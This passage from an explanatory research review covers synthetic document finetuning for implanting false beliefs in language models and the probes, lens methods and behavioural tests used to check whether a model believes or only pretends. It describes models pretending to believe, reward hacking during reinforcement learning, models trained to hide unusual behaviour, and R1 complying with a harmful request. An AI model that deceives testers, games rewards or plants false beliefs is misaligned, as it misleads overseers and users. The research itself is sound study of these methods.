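Surrounding a question with up to ten unrelated clauses didn't reduce belief in the implanted fact, so the model is probably doing more than giving a trained response to a simple question. Teaching the model about the technique beforehand, by training it on 40,000 paraphrases of a post about SDF, didn't reduce belief either.

### Belief or pretence

A model might also pass these tests by pretending to believe the fact. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a critique of the measures that Wang and colleagues used, tested this by prompting the same Llama model to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100% on all four measures, including the strictest, so the measures can't distinguish pretence from belief. Its scores stayed at or near 100% when the prompt also included the true fact or a statement that the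 model had learned something false.

Slocum and colleagues gave a model almost the same instruction, telling it to scrutinise its reasoning. Their model also did well on direct questions, but it did poorly after this instruction. The two studies used different facts, and it is unclear why their results differ. At the least, if a model still asserts an implanted fact after being told to doubt, that is not reliable proof of belief.

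Slocum and colleagues then put models in situations where acting on the false fact would cause real harm. Because models are also trained to avoid harm, this should lead a model that is only pretending to stop. On subtle facts and on events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave far fewer answers that fitted the false version than the SDF model did. This difference is better evidence against pretence, but it doesn't cover egregious facts, for which they report no such difference.

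### More time to think

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a longer chain might give them more chances to notice a contradiction. Slocum and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, using two facts from each grade except events after the cutoff. They varied the amount of reasoning in four ways:

1. They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought.
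2. They asked for increasingly deep and rigorous analysis.
3. They asked the model to think for a stated time, from five seconds to a full working day.
4. They forced an exact number of reasoning tokens, cutting off longer chains and preventing shorter ones from ending.

Each version also told the model to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and consistent. None of the four consistently reduced belief. In one chain about the cake, the model described 350°F as common advice but still settled on 450°F. It switched between the true and false answers during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did switch, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

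The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that. The result therefore shows that this model didn't use extra tokens well, and one that didn't repeat itself might do better. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models no incentive to question what they firmly believe. If later training rewarded such questioning, implanted facts might become less stable.

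### How a truth probe works

The remaining tests look inside the model. A truth probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations for one token at one layer, a list of numbers h, and estimates whether the statement is true:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

This is the formula from the one-layer example of gradient descent, with a constant b added. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. The list w defines a direction, and the probe outputs "true" when the activations extend far enough in that direction.

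Slocum and colleagues trained their probes in four steps:

1. Take descriptions of real things from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. One describes a Colombian airline.
2. Offer two categories, such as "company" and "plant", and append one of them as the answer. The right category makes a true statement and the wrong one a false statement.
3. Run 200 such statements through the edited model and record the activations at the last token in layer 35.
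4. Fit w and b so that the probe separates the true statements from the false ones.

Slocum and colleagues checked that the probes also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements. Then they applied the probes to multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts. For gravity, one statement ended with the inverse square law as the answer and the other with the inverse cube law. The implanted fact passed if the probe labelled both the false version true and the real version false. In a summary of the study, they explain that frequent mistakes of this kind suggest that the model really believes the fact.

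Facts implanted by SDF passed the probe's test at high rates in all but the most egregious grade. Facts that were only in the prompt also passed at high rates, though prompted models soon give up such facts under pressure. The probe may therefore detect what the model is treating as true in the current conversation, which can differ from what it would say without the prompt. An instruction to doubt lowered the probe's scores more for prompted models than for SDF models, consistent with how readily prompted models give up facts under pressure.

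The probe was also less reliable outside multiple-choice questions. On statements written as ordinary chat, it often gave the false version a high score even in the unedited model, so the chat scores are weak evidence of what editing changed.

### Probes that look for the implanted facts

The standard probe is trained only on facts that nobody implanted, so it could miss a difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues therefore built "adversarial probes", whose training data includes implanted facts labeled with their real truth values.

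They used the smaller Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, and implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model. They added 20 subjects with no implanted facts. They trained each probe on layer 15 activations from statements about 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. To succeed, a probe had to find one direction that separated true from false across many subjects, including the new one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, it could not succeed by labelling everything learned from synthetic documents as false.

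These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, whichever method was used to implant them. But with SDF, they missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. Slocum and colleagues call the facts the probes missed "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge.

The result for events before the cutoff is more informative, because the model had presumably been trained on reports of the real events, yet the probe found no usable trace of the conflict. For events after the cutoff, the model had no record of what really happened, so the probe's failure shows only that the model stored the story much as it stores other news. In both cases, a different training set or layer might still reveal a direction, and a difference could also take a form that no single direction captures.

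Even when a probe detects an implanted fact, the model may still believe it. A simplified example with two invented features shows why. One is how far the model treats a statement as true, and the other is how strongly it associates the statement with surprise.

| Statement | Treated as true | Surprise | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true | 1 | 0 | 1 (true) | 1 (true) |
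| Ordinary false | −1 | 0 | −1 (false) | −1 (false) |
| Implanted true | 1 | 0 | 1 (true) | 1 (true) |
| Implanted false | 1 | 1 | 1 (true) | −1 (false) |

The standard probe reads only the first feature. The adversarial probe subtracts twice the second feature from the first and so gets every label right. The model treats the implanted falsehood as true to exactly the same degree as an ordinary fact, but the adversarial probe has learned to recognise the falsehood by its association with surprise.

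Something like this may have happened in the real experiment. Slocum and colleagues analysed an adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. Some of the probe's strongest features were expected, such as one for conspiracy theories that counted against truth. Others counted in favour of truth and responded to normality or to people making cautious, traditional choices. The synthetic documents use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference.

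Another feature, which is harder to dismiss, responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as what would happen if someone pitched a baseball at 90% of the speed of light. It counted against a statement being true. The model may therefore store some implanted facts partly as "what if" stories, which would be closer to imagining them than to believing them.

Traces of synthetic training could matter even if they don't show disbelief. When Slocum and colleagues left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training, so that it could use any sign of synthetic text, it detected more of the events before the cutoff. A more capable model that knew about SDF might notice the same signs in itself and begin to doubt the facts associated with them.

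Sutradhar and Roger looked for disbelief using a Jacobian lens, which estimates what words a state in the middle of the model would lead to in the output. This didn't require training a probe on labelled statements. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared, including Chinese equivalents because the model was from the Qwen family. In models trained with SDF, these words were weak when the statement was the model's own implanted fact and stronger when it was a false fact from outside its training.

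For the outside facts, the researchers used text written by a different model, because the SDF model wouldn't assert them itself. That could have affected the comparison, but the pattern was similar when the model had only read the prompt. The result agrees with the standard probes on larger models, though a short list of words could miss doubt that a model represents in some other way.

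## Side effects and how far tests of belief can be trusted (2025 to 2026)

Training on thousands of documents about vipers changes weights that the model also uses for everything else. Early work on SDF mostly tested whether the model had come to believe the chosen fact, but in 2026 several groups studied what else had changed. Their results also matter for interpreting belief scores, because a model that has become more likely to accept any claim will also accept the implanted one.

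### Replies that run on and documents that leak out

A chat model ends each reply with a stop token, which it learned to produce in its later training. SDF documents aren't formatted as chats, so training on them can make the model less likely to produce this token. Researchers who build models for safety testing found that some replies began normally but continued past their proper end with random tokens or text like a web page. This happened in 2% to 10% of replies from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but almost never with Kimi K2.5. Adding stop tokens to the end of the documents didn't fix the problem. Some of the trained models also scored lower on tests of general knowledge and instruction following.

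Content from the documents can also turn up in unrelated answers. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined models trained partly on documents about PRISM-4, an invented AI system. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or the invented laboratory behind it. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection with the prompt. Asked what had inspired an author to write a book, one model credited the social dynamics around PRISM-4.

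Some of the damage that Arcadia Alignment reports may not be due to the documents. One model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%, but one of its makers replied that they had deliberately trained it without reasoning. A second round of training had also taught the models to hide their unusual behaviour. Another reader thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, except for a measure of how consistent a model's preferences are.

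### Telling real things from invented ones

SDF documents often describe companies, people and products that don't exist. Nutter and colleagues tested whether training on them makes a model more likely to accept other invented things as real. They gave the model text such as "Is tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" (tavoxidine is a name they made up) and compared the probabilities of the two endings:

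b = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

If the model gives "real" a probability of 0.06 and "fictional" 0.54, b is 0.1. The researchers averaged b over seven wordings and several system prompts, and adjusted for endings longer than one token. They then computed

separation = average b for real things − average b for invented things

and called the fall in separation after training "reality drift".

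They measured how consistent the model's preferences were by having it choose between two items at a time from a list of 500. For each pair, they estimated the probability P that the model prefers one item to the other, then averaged |2P − 1| over the pairs. A model that chose at random would score 0, and one that always chose the same item from a given pair would score 1.

The table gives the results, multiplied by 100, for five false facts in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Grafting trains the pretrained model on the documents, then adds the resulting change in weights to the finished chat model. "Stopped early" means SDF training stopped once belief reached about the same level as with grafting.

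| Method | Belief in the false facts | General ability | Separation of real from made-up | Consistency of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| SDF | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| SDF, stopped early | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

A consistency of 65 means choosing the preferred item about 83% of the time, and 31 means choosing it about 65%. Stopping early barely reduced the damage, so stronger belief does not fully explain it.

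Reality drift was much worse in models trained to show a behaviour, such as promoting themselves. In the same Qwen model, separation fell from 87.4 to 31.4. The score for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%, and the score for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. This may be because the documents about behaviours describe an invented AI system and its maker, whereas a false fact can concern something real.

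Nutter and colleagues think the damage arises because the documents interfere with the later stages of the model's training. As evidence, they trained a Qwen model on documents before its chat training. Its score for made-up things was only 5 points higher than that of a comparison model trained on ordinary web text instead. When they applied SDF to the comparison model after its chat training, the score rose far more, to 61, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 3%. This experiment changed all the weights, whereas most SDF uses LoRA.

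The DOCTAG marker also helps. In the models trained to show a behaviour, it cut the score for made-up things from 58.8% to 27.7% and the score for famous fictional ones from 51.7% to 25.7%, though it also weakened the intended behaviour.

Other evidence suggests that a model can keep most of its beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used a probe on an 8-billion-weight Llama model and found that its beliefs about unrelated subjects remained largely stable after SDF. Sutradhar and Roger used a version of the real-or-fictional test on 25 Qwen models with 8 billion weights, each trained on one false fact. The average score for invented things rose from 0.8% to 34.3%, but the score for famous fictional things reached only 6.3%, and real things scored about the same as before. Accuracy on three tests of general ability didn't change noticeably. Ordinary knowledge therefore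 seems to survive moderate training better than the ability to recognise that an unfamiliar name refers to nothing.

This complicates the tests of belief, because a model that accepts an implanted story about an invented zoologist may have learned about her from the documents, or may now accept unfamiliar names in general. A tester can tell which is true by asking the same questions about invented people who appear in none of the documents.

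### Training the fact out again

Someone who has kept the weight change can undo the edit exactly. If LoRA added BA to a matrix, subtracting BA restores the original weights and removes the side effects too. Someone who has only the edited model must rely on more training, and there is little evidence on how well that works. In a student project, *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, Le-Cascarino implanted a belief and then tried to train it out, tracking how well the model distinguished the true version from the false one.

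Implanted facts seem to survive later training. Wang and colleagues had found that training on mathematics left them intact. The Qwen model that was trained on its documents before chat training was then trained on 200,000 examples of conversation, science and programming. It still gave the invented things in those documents a score of 94% to 95%, against 53% in the comparison model. But none of this later training was meant to contradict the documents.

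The training loss does not favour falsehoods over truths, so the same method should be able to replace an implanted falsehood by training the model on documents that state the true version. This training might have its own side effects, and the model might keep traces of both versions.

### What else can produce a high score

The researcher who prompted a model to pretend that honey spoils quickly sees measurement as the central problem in changing a model's beliefs. In this view, a language model has a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that a tester can look up, and an edit may change some of these tendencies but not others. A measure is useful only if it captures the tendencies that matter for its purpose.

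Wang and colleagues had compared SDF with putting the false fact in the prompt. The critic's argument also makes this comparison a way to check the measures of belief. The critic doesn't think that a statement in the prompt makes a model believe it in the relevant sense, so any measure on which prompting scores highly has produced a false positive.

To test the measures, the critic trained Llama 3.3 on 10,000 documents about honey and compared it with prompted versions of the same model. Stating the false fact in the prompt worked poorly on three of the four measures. The critic then added ten examples of questions answered as if absurd statements were true, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior. With these examples, the prompted model beat the trained one on all four measures. The examples seemed to work as an instruction to pretend, so the critic tried giving that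 instruction directly.

The false positives can matter when researchers use the scores to choose between methods of implanting beliefs, because they may choose whichever method best produces pretence. The critic accepts that false positives don't matter for a model that no one has tried to deceive, since nobody normally tells a model to pretend.

The critic proposed making the false belief conflict with another of the model's goals, avoiding harm. The new implanted fact was that bleach is a good sports drink, and the questions came from users about to drink some. The critic expected the trained model to go along with the fact and the pretending model to refuse. The results didn't fit this prediction, but they are hard to interpret because, as another researcher pointed out, the trained model had barely learned the fact. That researcher suggested implanting a fact that is harmless by itself,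 such as that uranium is lighter than air, and then asking whether someone could safely jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

Slocum and colleagues later found that such conflicts did distinguish pretence from trained belief for some kinds of fact. But the method works only if the model drops the pretence when keeping it up would cause harm, and not every model does. The critic gave the reasoning model R1 a scenario that R1 recognised as fictional, and R1 still complied with a harmful request.

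A model may also act on a claim because it has learned that models like it do so. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training a Qwen model on documents saying that a claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. The model then acted on the claim to a moderate extent when doing so was harmless, and much less when it would harm the user. Putting the same information in the prompt had no such effect. The model may have been predicting what Qwen3 would do, or training on sentences containing the claim may have made the claim itself more probable, despite the denials. In either case, the model's behaviour would not show that it had accepted the claim as true.

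### One model for thousands of facts

These problems are more serious for the single model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to accept any fact in a marked part of its prompt. Their method resembles the learned optimisers of 2021. Both learn a general procedure from many practice facts and then apply it to new ones, but here the procedure is part of the model itself, and a new fact requires no change of weights.

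The number of different training facts mattered most. On simple questions about unseen facts, the 8-billion-weight Qwen model used the fact without citing the prompt in 65% of answers after training on 100 facts and in 86% after training on 10,000, a rise of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Adding documents about each fact helped much less. In a separate test with only 40 training facts, the rate rose from 8% to 21% with one document per fact, to 28% with 100, and to 32% with 500.

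The rate was lower on false statements from two public collections, at about 16% after training on 100 facts and 60% after 4,000. After training, a larger Qwen model, with 27 billion weights, went along with the stated fact about 90% of the time. It did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it mostly treated the fact as information it had been given.

In the test of resistance, a user asks about the fact, says that reliable sources contradict it, and then claims to have checked authoritative references. The model passes only if it asserts the fact at both the start and the end. The 8-billion-weight model did far better than the original model with the fact in its prompt, but it abandoned the fact more often than models trained by SDF on the fact itself. However, it kept more of the ability to recognise invented things, scoring 11.6% on average against 34.3% for the SDF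 models, where lower is better.

### Reading unspoken words

All these tests examine what the model writes. Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, as they had with the SDF models, to see which words the model's internal states would lead to. The lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

Let h be the list of numbers that the model holds for one token after some middle layer. A small change to h affects the numbers at the final layer, for that token and the ones after it. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. Its value differs from text to text, so researchers average it over many texts to get a single matrix J for each layer, which captures the general effect of a state and not its role in one sentence. The lens then skips the remaining layers:

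word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own output matrix, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens. For a state in the middle of a sentence about a viper, the list might include "snake" or "danger" even if neither word appears in the text.

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten tokens came from a list of 50 English and Chinese words for falsity or their variants. They averaged the count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. The table shows the counts just after the model had read a fact in its prompt, before any question.

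| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| SDF | Its own implanted fact | 0.006 |
| SDF | Another model's implanted fact | 0.324 |
| Trained on many facts | False, not in training | 0.013 |
| Trained on many facts | True | 0.010 |

In the original model, false facts brought up words related to falsity, and true facts almost never did. This difference almost disappeared in the model trained on many facts. The SDF models also reacted less than the original model to false facts they hadn't been trained on, which could be another sign that SDF makes a model slightly more credulous in general.

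Fine-tuning might have changed the model's internal states so much that a lens fitted to the original model could no longer read them. Sutradhar and Roger checked this by fitting a new lens to each trained model and got the same results.

A further test makes the low counts harder to interpret. With simple false statements in the prompt, the original model averaged 1.46 falsity words when the statement was in the marked part and 1.74 when it was elsewhere. The trained models averaged at most 0.01 in the marked part and 0.31 to 0.34 elsewhere, so training made them less likely to react to false statements anywhere in the prompt. The low counts in the marked part may mean that the model accepts statements there, or only that it no longer prepares to object to them.

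If the count of falsity words measured belief, the model should abandon facts with higher counts more easily when a user pushes back. The model trained on documents showed no such relationship (a rank correlation of 0.03). A moderate one (−0.37) appeared only after the additional reinforcement learning.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its inventors call it approximate and incomplete. A model could represent a conflict between two facts without being close to saying "false", and the lens would probably miss the conflict.

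### Rewarding the model for passing the test

After the document training, the model sometimes wrote that "the provided facts state" something before using it. Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to discourage this. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it met their standard for belief and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that before this training, out of 100 answers, 30 use the fact as the model's own knowledge, 60 use it and cite the prompt, and 10 reject it. The belief rate is 30%, and the citations distinguish the first group from the second. Training could raise the rate to 90% either by making the model treat the fact as its own knowledge or by merely removing the words "the provided facts state" from the 60 answers that cite the prompt. Both changes earn the same reward, so the new score doesn't show which one happened. The training has also removed the citations that previously showed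 a tester when the model attributed the fact to the prompt.

Some early attempts show how easily a model can earn a reward in the wrong way. One version gave credit for referring to the prompt indirectly. The belief rate reached 95%, but between 78% and 93% of the answers that counted as belief cited the prompt when the question was about the fact itself. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the model nearly stopped writing reasoning and scored 100%.

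Sutradhar and Roger used different kinds of questions for testing than for training, which guards against memorised replies. However, in the main tests an answer counts as belief only if it doesn't cite the prompt, and a habit of not citing can carry over to new questions. The test with a persistent user is more independent because the reward never covered a second or third turn. On 80 facts, the model kept to its position in 47% of conversations before the reinforcement learning and 55% after it, so there may have been a small real gain.

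The lens was not part of the reward either, but it isn't completely independent, because it estimates what a model is likely to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes training a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it. Afterwards, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted. A reward for never calling a fact false could likewise remove the word "false" from the lens. The reward can't explain the low counts before the reinforcement learning, but by then the documents had already trained the model to write about false facts without expressing doubt.

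A stricter test would reward the model for revealing what it knows. One researcher has proposed teaching a model 100 false facts, training it to tell 50 of them from true ones, and checking whether it can then pick out the other 50. The model could not have memorised the answers for those 50, and the training would discourage it from pretending to believe false facts. The test resembles the adversarial probes of Slocum and colleagues, but it trains the model itself instead of looking for a single direction in its activations.

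Passing this test wouldn't prove that the model had disbelieved the facts all along, because the model might recognise signs of the synthetic documents instead. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such signs by comparing models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after narrow training, including SDF on false facts. Adding the difference back to a model's activations made it write text resembling its training data. A language model with access to this evidence identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than one that could only question the trained model. Like the adversarial probes, the proposed test would therefore need implanted true facts as well. If the model still failed to pick out the falsehoods, that would be much stronger evidence of belief than a high score on questions it had been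 rewarded for answering.
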